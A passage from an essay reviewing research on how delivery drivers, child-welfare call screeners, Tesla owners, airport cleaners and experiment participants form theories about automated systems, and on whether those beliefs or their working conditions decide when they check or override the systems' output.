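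These large savings are good evidence that the old way of choosing routes wasted miles. Holland and colleagues say that ORION's adjustments to the base route beat the drivers' on average. But the figures cover everything that came with the program, including corrected maps and planners who learned to divide parcels between vans more sensibly. They also come from comparing the operation under ORION with the same operation before it, when drivers had no ORION plan to override. So they don't measure how much UPS later lost when drivers overrode good routes.

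The UPS employees also concede that some drivers can do better than ORION, partly because a fast program that takes shortcuts misses things a person would easily notice.

### What drivers said

Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the drivers' union, gave a much less favorable account in *Meet ORION* (2014). Drivers had told the group of instructions to deliver on both sides of a divided road that they couldn't cross, and to go the wrong way down a one-way street because the next stop was closest in raw mileage. The group also pointed out that ORION couldn't allow for closed roads, weather or accidents, and that on many routes a driver has to unload some bulky items early to make room to move in the van.

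These are complaints about missing facts, and a map error is a perfectly good reason to override. The plan also stayed fixed once the van had left, Transport Topics reported in 2016, so a driver who met a closed road was the only one who could respond to it. (FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* later described a planned version that would recalculate routes during the day.)

UPS said it wanted drivers to use their judgement. According to TDU, however, the company's target was for drivers to follow the route 85% of the time, and managers called in those who fell short or drove more miles than ORION had projected. TDU advised drivers who got senseless instructions to "put the problem back on management and then work as directed", and to keep a record. Drivers who take that advice will follow routes they think are absurd, so high compliance at UPS is weak evidence that the rides and explanations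 persuaded anyone. This is especially true since the vans carried sensors, which one driver, speaking to Michigan Public (2014), compared to "big brother".

Some drivers did talk about foresight itself. Tim Ahn, who had driven full-time for 20 years, told Rosenbush and Stevens that ORION had him do things in the morning that he wouldn't have thought of and that saved him miles later in the day. Other drivers couldn't see why they should deliver in a neighbourhood in the morning and return to it in the afternoon. One who had used ORION since mid-2014 called it illogical. He accepted that it saved a colleague on a rural route more than 20 miles a day, but said that it had added miles to his own urban routes when UPS combined them. His judgement was more careful than blanket disbelief, and he may well have been right about his own routes.

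*mistakes to look for in orion*, an undated drivers' page, offers a theory about why ORION makes drivers pass some stops and serve them on the way back down the same road, sometimes next door to a house where they have just delivered. It says ORION is "leaving you bread crumbs" so that the driver will follow its planned route. The page calls this inefficient because the house numbers on a rural dead end may face only one way, and two neighbouring deliveries might have needed only one stop.

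The writer of that page accepts that ORION plans, but complains that it does so to control the driver. The delivery order could also be arbitrary, and a driver could see a purpose that isn't there. On a dead-end road, the van passes every house twice, so delivering on the way in covers the same distance as delivering on the way out. Unless a later stop has a deadline, the program may have no basis for choosing one order over the other.

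That theory matters for the operations-research case because it leads to the same resistance as a belief that the program is short-sighted. The page suggests marking certain streets as one-way on ORION's map to "coerce" the program into keeping them in the established order. Explaining that ORION looks at the whole route would not reduce this driver's resistance, because the driver already thinks it does.

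Amazon drivers complain about doubling back too. Magzter's *13 Things What Your Amazon Driver Wants You to Know* includes the remark that their computer-generated routes "make no sense". These anecdotes show that drivers sometimes find good plans as baffling as bad ones, but not how often they override the good ones.

### Couriers in Shanghai

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025), a study from the Spanish business school IESE, is the best source of data on what drivers actually choose. It uses six months of records from Cainiao, a large Chinese delivery company, covering 1,733 couriers and more than 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. Restricting the data to routes of 3 to 19 stops left 54,390 routes and 354,190 choices of where to go next.

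The records didn't include any company plan, so the researchers made their own. They trained a model to predict a courier's travel time between two stops at a given hour, then computed the order of remaining stops with the shortest total time, and repeated this after every delivery. They call the first stop in that order the algorithm's recommendation. They say they don't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so a courier who "deviated" may never have seen a recommendation.

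Couriers went to the recommended stop 47% of the time. The figure was 65% with two packages left and under 30% with 14 or more. Part of that drop comes from having more stops to choose from. A courier choosing at random would pick the recommended one half the time with two packages left and only 7% of the time with 14.

To separate the influences on each choice, the researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for studying how people pick one option from several. It gives each possible stop a score V and turns the scores into probabilities:

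P(stop j) = exp(V for stop j) ÷ sum of exp(V) over all remaining stops

In the simpler of their two versions, the score is

V = 0.501 × (is the recommended stop) − 1.265 × log(distance) − 0.318 × log(time) + 0.393 × (is on the outer edge of the remaining area) − 0.009 × (is to the left)

The first number means that couriers were 1.65 times as likely to choose the recommended stop as an otherwise identical one, since exp(0.501) = 1.65. Their choices therefore leaned towards the efficient route, but they favoured nearby stops more strongly. The researchers calculated that once the recommended stop was 37% further away than a rival, in both distance and time, couriers were more likely to choose the rival. In the van example, the business is three times as far from the depot as the house.

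Physical distance mattered much more than travel time, even though couriers run short of time. The researchers describe the pattern as a short-sighted preference for quick wins, but the preference for stops on the outer edge fits that description less well. They suggest that clearing the edges gives a sense of accomplishment. It also leaves a more compact area for later, so couriers may be roughly planning ahead.

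The second version of the model let these influences vary with the situation. Couriers gave much more weight to distance when they had many packages left. Near the end of a route, the recommended stop remained more attractive than the alternative until it was about 110% further away, compared with only 32% at the start. People seem to fall back on the nearest stop when the routing problem is too big to solve in their heads, which is also when a planning program can help most.

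The evening rush hour made nearby stops even more attractive. Rush hour had a tiny effect on whether couriers followed the recommendation, negative in this model but positive in others the researchers tried. Couriers who had worked more days gave distance a little less weight and chose the recommended stop slightly more often.

The typical route that couriers chose took 54% longer than the computed best one, according to the model's predictions. That is probably an overestimate. A program that picks the route with the shortest predicted time will tend to favour routes whose times were predicted too low, and this one did not account for when an office would be open or a customer at home. The researchers looked for signs that couriers knew more about traffic than the model captured. If they had, the routes the model rated worst should have gone better than predicted, but there was no such relationship.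 This rules out better knowledge of traffic, but not better knowledge of customers or opening hours.

### Do deviations cost much?

*Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018), an earlier master's project at MIT, did have the company's real plans, and its results look quite different. It compared planned and actual stop orders on 55,525 routes that a large soft-drink company ran over a year in Mexico and the United States. Crews departed from the planned order on 75% of routes, and on those routes about 55% of the segments differed from the plan. Both the IESE study and a later German one cite the 75% as a share of deliveries, which overstates how much the crews deviated.

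Yet the changes added only 2.6% to the distance, measured in straight lines between stops. American crews changed the order on 80% of routes and added 1.7%. Mexican crews changed it on only 46% but added 12.1%. As in Shanghai, crews deviated more on routes with more customers, and their changes added more distance.

Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations added no economic value. But they only measured distance, and a crew that drives an extra 1.7% to find a parking space or catch a shopkeeper before lunch could easily gain more than it loses. The 2.6% and the 54% don't directly conflict, because one compares distances with a company's plan and the other compares predicted times with a computed ideal. Still, the MIT figures suggest that ignoring a plan can be extremely common and add fairly little distance. A firm that sees four in five crews reorder their stops shouldn't assume it is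 losing much.

In *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, Dieter, Caron and Schryen of Paderborn University in Germany assume, more generously, that drivers have useful knowledge. They treat patterns in past routes as mostly tacit knowledge, reasoning that many drivers share knowledge about traffic and parking, whereas personal preferences differ and so won't produce consistent patterns. They therefore propose that a planner should stay within a set distance of the route a driver would probably have taken.

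Dieter and colleagues tested the method on 6,112 Amazon routes from five American metropolitan areas. A neural network trained on past routes correctly predicted the next customer 79% of the time. A rule that always picked the nearest customer in the current cluster was right 75.5% of the time, so most of what the network predicted needed no special knowledge of the city. The Shanghai results also cast doubt on the assumption, because many couriers share a preference for nearby stops. Dieter and colleagues acknowledge that only information about why drivers chose their routes could separate knowledge from preference, and the Amazon data contain neither the drivers' reasons nor the original plans.

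Missing plans make another finding hard to interpret. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds in the same Amazon data that drivers systematically depart from the shortest routes by finishing one zone before starting the next. This pattern may reflect the company's plan rather than the drivers' habits, because according to Dieter and colleagues, Amazon groups customers into clusters and requires drivers to finish each one before moving on.

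The Paderborn calculations help show when look-ahead planning is worth following. They scored routes on a combination of travel time and penalties for missed delivery windows. The planner improved on the predicted driver routes by at most 4% when there was no penalty, and by about 28% when the penalty was very high. Most of the improvement depended on deadlines, as in the van example. Small departures from the predicted route also achieved most of the gain, which supports UPS's decision to keep ORION close to what drivers already did.

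### Other reasons to stop at the house

None of the routing studies asked drivers whether they thought the program looked ahead. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul measured how far ahead couriers themselves seemed to plan, which doesn't show what they believed about software. A courier could pick the nearest door every time while believing the company's software is excellent, or without using any software.

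Habit alone would make a driver stop at the house. Holland and colleagues point out that UPS had trained a generation of drivers to follow a regular pattern. Comfort would too, since delivering early leaves one less parcel in the way. So would local knowledge, as with the closed road, or a wish to help someone else, as with logistics planners who overrode correct decisions to protect colleagues. In *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning*, Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen (2025) used more than 20,000 routes from a Norwegian logistics company to predict deviations 19% more accurately than existing methods, but predicting that a driver will stop at the house doesn't show which of these motives is responsible.

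Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing what drivers know about the program or which routes it gives them. If drivers override because they think the program is short-sighted, then learning that it compares whole routes should make them more willing to drive past the house. Learning this shouldn't matter to a driver who wants the parcel out of the way or knows that the road is closed. A driver acting on habit should keep to the old order even when the new one involves no visible sacrifice.

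In the version of ORION that Rosenbush and Stevens describe, each UPS driver's handheld device offered two routes in the morning, one from ORION and one from the older system, and drivers who rejected ORION's route had to explain why. By comparing those explanations with the day's traffic and deliveries, UPS could have distinguished drivers who thought the program had made a mistake from drivers who had information it lacked.

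## The view that workers' own theories help them catch errors

Ethnographers study a workplace by watching people work and asking about what they do. Those who study AI at work tend to consider workers' folk theories more useful than human-factors or operations researchers do. They argue that a technically wrong theory can still help a worker recognize where the system fails.

A driver might say that a partly automated car "can't see" over the top of a hill. This may be a poor explanation, because the driver knows nothing about the car's cameras or software. But it also serves as a warning to take care at hilltops. That warning can still be right, and it gets the driver's hands on the wheel in time.

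To support this view fully, a study would have to show that workers catch real errors and that their theories help them do it. Research on child-welfare call screeners comes closest.

### A forecast of the next two years

When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, screeners have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that uses data from several public agencies to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20.

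*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the version the county used at first. One model estimated how likely the county was to remove each child from home, and another estimated how likely someone was to report the child again. The program turned these estimates into scores and showed the highest one for any child on the call. If a child's removal score reached 18, the program labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the county then needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

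The score forecasts bad outcomes over the next two years. It isn't based on a plan, and it doesn't estimate whether a child is in immediate danger.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37 hours of observation and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors, roughly five years after the tool arrived. Most of them knew very little about how the tool worked, and one screener asked the interviewer to explain it. The county had published documentation online but told its staff little because it feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

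The workers investigated the tool themselves. They bet on what score a family would get before running it. Sometimes they ran it without one relative, ran it again with that relative included, and compared the two scores. A comparison with the tool's documentation shows that many of their conclusions were right.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
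| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: juvenile probation and some health records raised it, other health records lowered it, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
| More people on a report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
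| The allegation makes little or no difference (some workers) | Wrong since 2018, when the county added broad categories of allegation |

The mistake about family size could do harm. A screener who sees a score of 17 for a family with five children may attribute it to the family's size and wrongly discount it, when the number of children actually lowered the score.

A correct belief about the tool can also lead a worker to change the score itself. One participant, who knew that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if they seemed likely to raise it unfairly. The county feared this kind of adjustment. It may correct a real flaw in the tool, but a count of overrides would not include it.

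### Looking too far ahead

The belief that mattered most was about what the score forecast. Workers often pointed out that it concerned the long term, whereas they saw their own job as keeping children safe now. One said that the risk of removal within two years had "very little to do with immediate safety". (A supervisor worried, though, that some screeners might take "risk" to mean immediate danger.)

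These workers accepted that the tool looked ahead, but several gave it less weight because they thought it looked too far ahead for the decision they were making. Their behavior fits neither human-factors researchers' expectation that people defer to a system when they believe it has foresight, nor operations researchers' expectation that people override it when they doubt its foresight.

Many of the workers' overrides follow from their theories about the tool. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that a high score was easy to recognise as wrong when the only complaint was that a teenager was missing school, since truancy doesn't put a 15-year-old at high risk. The score was high because of the teenager's history with other public programs. That history may well predict trouble within two years, but it is weak evidence about the call that has just come in.

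Other overrides relied on facts the model lacked. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behavior by a visiting relative, and the workers chose to investigate. These workers were in the same position as a UPS driver who knows about a road closure that isn't in ORION's data.

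Sometimes the model's data included the facts but not the reason behind them. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and every report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to the callers can tell that the number of reports reflects the dispute.

The county intended the score to draw attention to risks that workers would miss if they focused only on immediate danger. All four supervisors and four of the screeners said they used the score to help decide when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. Even workers who were open to considering long-term risk were confused about how to combine it with an allegation that seemed minor.

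### Mistaken by whose measure?

How many overrides count as mistakes depends on what makes one choice better than another. In an invented example, the tool gives high scores to 50 calls about teenagers who are missing school. A screener finds no sign of danger and overrides all 50 scores. Over the next two years, the county removes 12 of the teenagers from home, one of whom was in immediate danger when the call came in.

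Twelve of the overrides were mistaken by the tool's measure, and one by the screener's. Following the score would have meant 50 investigations. Whether they would have been worthwhile depends on whether an early visit would have helped the other 11 teenagers who were later removed, which neither count includes. An accurate forecast of trouble doesn't show that acting on it now would prevent it.

One screener saw another problem with the tool's measure. The screener argued that the agency's involvement is bound to raise the risk of removal because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". If a high score leads to an investigation that results in a removal that would not otherwise have happened, the score will look correct partly because people followed it.

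The worker's measure can be too generous in a different way, because anyone can defend an override by claiming they had another goal. That defence is convincing only if someone can check whether the override served that goal. For the screeners, this would mean finding out how many of the children in the calls they screened out were harmed in the following weeks.

The conflict between goals is clearer in logistics. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years. They overrode some of its correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. For instance, a planner might refuse to give the same driver the hardest run three days in a row, even if that schedule would be cheapest.

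Such a planner overrides the system because its plan leaves out a cost that the planner cares about. The planner can do this while still believing that the system looks ahead and has made no error by its own standards. These overrides may be good decisions, but they aren't examples of workers catching the system's mistakes, and a company would also be wrong to read them as distrust.

### When the score really was wrong

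The overrides that Kawakami and colleagues describe sound sensible, but the study can't show how often the workers were right. A programming fault gave researchers a rare chance to find out. After the tool's launch, some database queries returned zeros instead of real entries, so screeners saw some wrong scores. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct score, but a few were far off.

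De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate what the scores should have been and compare them with what the county did. They left out cases the county was required to investigate, such as those involving sexual abuse. If workers had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have been equally likely to investigate calls with similar displayed scores, whether or not those scores were correct.

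Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among calls that displayed a score of 11 to 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The mandatory label also had less influence when it was wrong. The county investigated 66% of all calls that displayed the label but 57% of those that displayed it by mistake, even though declining to investigate a labeled call required a supervisor's approval.

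Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the top band, they showed no clear difference in how they responded to inflated and correct scores. This may be because a screener who opens the file can see and weigh family history that the tool missed, but may find nothing so obvious when a score is inflated.

The corrected score is only a forecast, so a worker who agrees with it isn't necessarily right. But the investigations that followed support the workers' choices. In the 11 to 15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the caseworkers who follow up these calls don't see the score, so it is unlikely to have swayed them.

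This is strong evidence that frontline workers can make up for an AI's errors in real and difficult work, but much weaker evidence that their theories of the AI helped. The family's file was correct all along, so a screener who never looked at the score and judged only from the call and the file would have produced the same pattern.

The tool seemed to change workers' decisions. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. That share was about as high when the fault had pushed the displayed score far below the correct one. If the displayed score had caused the rise, those calls should not have shown it. Large errors were uncommon, so this may be partly chance. The tool's arrival may also have prompted workers to read the files more carefully.

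De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the screeners could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. The researchers worked from past records and didn't ask anyone what they believed about the tool.

Kawakami and colleagues did ask, and they watched workers compare scores with what they knew about a case, which supports the explanation that access to other information mattered. But they observed only 21 decisions made with the tool and could not tell which scores were wrong. By then, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. Their study shows that beliefs influenced overrides, and the other study shows that workers avoided errors, but nobody has connected a particular belief to a particular error.

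### What the car can see

Drivers have less time than call screeners to check a system's output against other information, so a ready-made rule about where the system fails could be more useful to them. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 Americans, 12 of them Tesla owners, whose cars could steer and control their own speed but still needed a driver ready to take over. They were private owners rather than frontline workers, and nobody had assigned them the car or reviewed how often they overruled it.

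Many of their theories were about what the car could see. One Tesla owner said his car would try to stop at the top of a hill because it "couldn't see that there was road over there". He also said it would hand control back at a sharp bend on a country road if it couldn't see around the corner. Whatever the software was doing, thinking in terms of sight let him connect two places that look different and expect trouble at both, which a list of past failures wouldn't have done.

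Other owners described the car as if it were deciding what to do. One said that at complicated junctions his Tesla would be "trying to figure out which way to go", and that sometimes it looked as if it was "committing to the wrong road". He usually took over at that point, which is not what the human-factors view would predict from someone who talks about a car's intentions. He may only have been speaking figuratively, and someone can also see a car as having an intention while thinking the intention is a bad one.

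Perry and Ammari call rules about where the car fails "negative folk theories". One owner had learned that his car didn't slow down enough when it left a highway for a rural road. Another had driven through roadworks where the painted line ran underneath a concrete barrier, and he advised taking control wherever the lines do that, a rule that works without any theory.

Rules about where the car succeeds are riskier. One owner's car swerved around a deer but drove straight through large boxes and potholes. Another owner said his car wouldn't avoid anything that didn't look like a traffic cone, which would include the deer. A driver who wrongly believes the cone rule will sometimes take over unnecessarily, but one who wrongly expects the car to swerve may wait too long, like the driver at Volvo's test track who thought the car would steer away from the bag.

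A wrong warning is therefore fairly harmless in a car, because taking the wheel is usually safe. The call screeners have no equally safe choice. If a screener wrongly decides that the score is unreliable for large families, the county may fail to visit a child who needs help. If the screener recommends an investigation every time to be safe, some families go through needless investigations and caseworkers have more work.

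Some failures didn't fit any of the owners' theories. Several owners described phantom braking, in which the car suddenly slows for no visible reason. One suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it. The owner who had made sense of the car's behavior at hilltops and bends wondered whether an optical illusion was affecting the camera, but admitted that he hadn't worked out "the latest bout". He also said he was always a split second from grabbing the wheel, which he found exhausting. He joked that on an ordinary highway, by contrast, "you can sing and dance and eat dinner in there", as long as you held the wheel and watched the road.

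A good theory is useful partly because it lets people save their attention for the places where they need it, but they may then relax in the wrong places. Perry and Ammari warn that mistaken theories could lead to misplaced trust or the wrong kind of intervention, but they didn't test whether the owners' rules were accurate or whether owners with better rules caught more errors. They also relied on what people remembered, and drivers can't build rules from failures they didn't notice.

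### A correct diagnosis without the power to act

*Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) is a 20-month study of a trial of four floor-cleaning robots at an airport in the US Rust Belt. It included workshops with 16 of the cleaners who had to look after the robots. The cleaners' theory, which matched the designers' account, was that the robots needed a static place with few people, unlike an airport concourse in the daytime.

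The workers had good reasons for their view. One had noticed that a robot would jerk back and forth when people passed on both sides of it, and sometimes kept jerking after they had gone. She compared it to a car with bad tires. Another pointed out that the robots spilled a lot of water when they stopped abruptly. New signs could also block the path a robot had mapped. The company that made the robots had indeed designed them for areas with little foot traffic.

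That agreement makes this the clearest example of workers correctly identifying a system's limits without technical training. However, the cleaners could do little with this knowledge. Most had no training on the robots and had to radio a shift manager when one went wrong. Four cleaners wanted an app to send a robot where it was needed, such as to a coffee spill. Managers said airport administrators had decided to keep the robots running during the day, and many cleaners thought the robots were there "just for show".

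The cleaners noticed the problem and cleaned up after it, but they couldn't move the robots to the night shift, when the building was nearly empty. A study that counted only corrected errors would have made their theory look useless.

The call screeners had more authority, but some still followed scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team tracked how often workers overrode the mandatory label, and workers believed they could get into trouble for doing it too often. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then saw the same screener switch from screening out a call to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The screener said "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory label.

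### When the system changes

Workers build their theories from how the system behaved in the past, so an update can make those theories out of date. Some of the Allegheny workers still thought public assistance raised the score years after the county had removed welfare records from the model. Others had trouble finding any stable pattern. One supervisor ran the tool several times on what seemed to be the same information and saw the score fall from 14 to 7.

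The logistics experts had come to trust their planning system over the years, even though they could point out its flaws. According to *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, the system's inconsistency and the frequent attempts to improve it disrupted that trust, because they made the system harder to understand and control. An update may fix more errors than it introduces and still leave the system's overseers worse at spotting the errors that remain.

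The experts may have grown to trust a flawed system because they had learned when to step in, or only because they had got used to its flaws. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis that combines interviews with logistics professionals and several experiments, gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. It found that familiarity made people more tolerant of an AI's errors, and cautions that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

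The robot company tested early versions of its software in the airport's concourses. Two shift managers showed Kang and Fox four places where a robot had left its usual route, including one where it ran into a concession stand and another where it narrowly missed a restaurant's bar stools. The managers believed all four incidents had followed remote software updates. They may have been right, but the senior manager said he was often unsure when the company had made an update, so he couldn't reliably check. He told the researchers he wanted to know how each update might change the robots' routes and behavior, but didn't need to know what was in it.

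## Does the belief change checking, or do working conditions?

The human-factors, operations-research and ethnographic views differ on how workers' beliefs change behavior, but all assume that they do. Working conditions may explain the behavior instead. A call screener may accept a risk score without reading the file because twelve other calls are waiting, or because nobody will ask who approved it. The airport cleaners understood the robots' limits quite well but still couldn't move them to the night shift. If time, accountability and authority explain most of what workers do, a company could correct every mistaken belief about AI foresight and still see the same errors get through.

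Workplace studies can't easily separate the effects of beliefs and working conditions because the two tend to vary together. For example, a team that is always short of time also has less chance to learn how its system works. Experiments are more useful here because they can change one and hold the other constant, although most of their participants weren't frontline workers.

### When a belief can make a difference

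In the earlier Bayes calculation, checking an odd-looking step was worthwhile when

chance that the step is wrong > cost of a check ÷ cost of a missed error

The worker's belief affects the left side of this rule (64% or 18% in that example), and working conditions mostly affect the right side (three minutes divided by ten minutes, or 30%).

Suppose a rushed worker's three-minute check also delays other work by four minutes, so the worker loses seven minutes in all. A second worker has to spend 20 minutes explaining any error that gets through, which brings the total time lost per error to 30 minutes. A third has no power to correct the system, so a check saves no time.

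| Conditions | Threshold for checking | Worker who thinks the system is short-sighted (64%) | Worker who thinks it looks ahead (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 30% | Checks | Doesn't check |
| Rushed | 70% | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |
| Has to explain errors | 10% | Checks | Checks |
| Can't correct the system | Never worthwhile | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |

The belief changes what the worker does only in the first row. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and real workers don't do sums before deciding whether to open a file. But the example shows how an experiment could find no effect of belief because its participants were rushed. So evidence that working conditions matter isn't necessarily evidence against the importance of beliefs.

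### A lesson on how a writing tool works

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) changed what people knew about an AI tool and kept the task the same. They asked 48 people, mostly in their twenties, to write a cover letter for a customer service job at a fictional company. The participants weren't frontline workers, and the researchers chose people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had 15 minutes to write about 300 words and could ask for five more minutes.

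Whenever a participant pressed the Tab key, the tool showed up to five suggestions from an older OpenAI language model for continuing the letter. The researchers programmed the software to add one spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions. Participants could insert a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. They could also type instructions in a box to steer the suggestions.

Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how a language model produces a list of suggestions, how the tool filters that list, and how the text already in the letter affects what comes next.

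People who took the longer lesson handed in letters with more mistakes, though the researchers had expected it to make them better at oversight. Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, flagged about 1.6 mistakes per 100 words in the other group's letters. The gap between the groups was two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67), or roughly two extra mistakes in a 300-word letter if both groups varied by about the same amount.

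Yet the two groups used the tool in much the same way, as the logs show.

| Measure | Taught how to use the tool | Also taught how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Accepted suggestions as a share of requests | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Share of accepted text deleted soon afterwards | 17.3% | 17.9% |
| Share of the letter the participant typed | 60.9% | 57.8% |
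| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |

Only the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words was statistically significant. If someone had accepted suggestions without reading them, about 40% would have contained mistakes. Both groups did much better than that, so both were checking, but the group with the longer lesson seems to have accepted more faulty suggestions.

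That evidence is fragile. Rismani and colleagues looked at the accepted mistakes only after seeing the surprising result for the letters, and they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. By chance, 16 of the 24 participants in the shorter-video group were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 in the other group. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes was no longer significant (p = 0.073). They didn't make the same adjustment to the Grammarly count. Since participants typed about 60% of each letter themselves, some of the extra mistakes may have been their own.

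A pilot with eight people had also suggested the opposite. Mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had only the basic lesson, compared with 11% of those accepted by people who also learned how the tool worked. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but this reversal is a reason to wait for a larger study before telling companies that explanations do harm.

Even if the result is real, it isn't clear why the lesson would make people less careful. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the lesson made the tool seem more competent, which led to too much trust. People who took the lesson did rate the tool easier to use (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9), although the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared. But participants in both groups noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so the lesson hadn't persuaded them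 that the tool was flawless.

The part of the lesson about filtering may have been misleading. In a quiz after the videos, 79% of the people with the longer lesson knew that the tool filters its suggestions, compared with 21% of the others. This was the largest difference on any question. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but someone who hears only that there is a filter could easily assume it also removes mistakes.

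Another possibility is that the longer video tired people out. When asked a very easy question, whether the tool used AI at all, about a fifth of those who watched it answered wrong, while everyone in the other group got it right. The researchers suspect that people misread the question, perhaps partly because of the video's length. If tired people also read the suggestions less carefully, an experiment on beliefs would have picked up an effect of working conditions.

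The lesson described the tool as offering likely continuations of the last sentence. Most people would probably take this to mean that the tool doesn't look ahead, although, as the accountant example showed, predicting text doesn't rule out planning. The group with the longer lesson didn't catch more mistakes, which suggests that thinking of a system as short-sighted isn't enough to make people vigilant.

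This experiment is only weak evidence about foresight, because 75% of the people who hadn't had that part of the lesson already believed the same thing, compared with 92% of those who had. That gap could easily be chance. The experiment mostly changed other beliefs, such as the one about the filter. But it does cast doubt on the simpler assumption that people who know more about how a system works will oversee it better.

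### Machines, tools and companions

A larger pair of experiments gave people a much more explicit account of how language models work. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines that predict the next word, add it to the text and repeat. Another presented them as tools and gave tips on using them, and the third as companions that understand people and care about them. The researchers recruited American adults online, none with a background in computer science, and some watched no video.

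In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 people rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to the ratings.

The companion video raised perceived agency but not trust. People who watched it rated their trust in language models' output at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those who watched the tool video. In the driving simulator, by contrast, giving the car a name, Iris, and a voice made people trust it more. Presenting a system as a useful tool may win more trust than presenting it as someone who cares.

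The second experiment, nine months later, measured reliance. The 604 participants answered eight difficult factual questions. For each one, they read a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta, then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were correct, and half contradicted themselves, regardless of whether they were correct. For example, one response said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there had been completely banned.

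These participants also rated ten mental capacities, which included reasoning, remembering, having intelligence and having intentions, but not planning or forecasting. Having intentions is the closest to foresight, but not very close, since someone can intend to help without working out any later steps.

Overall reliance was almost the same whichever video participants had seen, with their answers matching Theta's between 74% and 77% of the time. The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, so this is fairly good evidence that such a belief can change without affecting how often people agree with a model's answer. The result counts against the simple idea that perceived agency leads to over-reliance, at least for low-stakes trivia questions.

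The one exception was that people who had seen the machine video were the most sensitive to responses that contradicted themselves. Everyone relied less on these responses, but the machine-video group agreed with 57% of them and 87% of the consistent ones, compared with 62% and 85% for participants as a whole. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

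The participants weren't necessarily catching more errors. Half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so rejecting them all would have been wrong half the time. In ordinary use, though, a contradiction is probably a warning sign, and noticing one at least shows that the person was reading carefully.

One description of a language model as short-sighted was associated with less careful checking, and another with more. The kind of error may explain the difference. Someone who has just learned that a model writes one word at a time has a reason to expect it to lose track of what it said earlier and contradict itself, but no reason to expect bad spelling. If this explanation is right, a theory of how an AI works makes people alert to the errors the theory predicts, much as the Tesla owner who thought about what the car could see was ready for trouble at hilltops. It may not help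 them notice other errors. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

It is also odd that the machine video affected reliance on contradictory answers but not the ratings of mental capacities. Either the video changed a belief that the ratings didn't measure, such as a belief about foresight, or it put people in a more critical mood.

### Being answerable for errors

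Le and Kunz make the clearest case for working conditions in *When humans stop thinking*. They argue that people stop checking AI output mainly because nobody holds them accountable for checking it. They call this AI complacency, define it as intentionally neglecting to validate what an AI produces, and distinguish it from deferring to an AI because the user believes it has more expertise. This distinction is close to the one between conditions and beliefs, so their six experiments, with 1,370 participants, are especially relevant.

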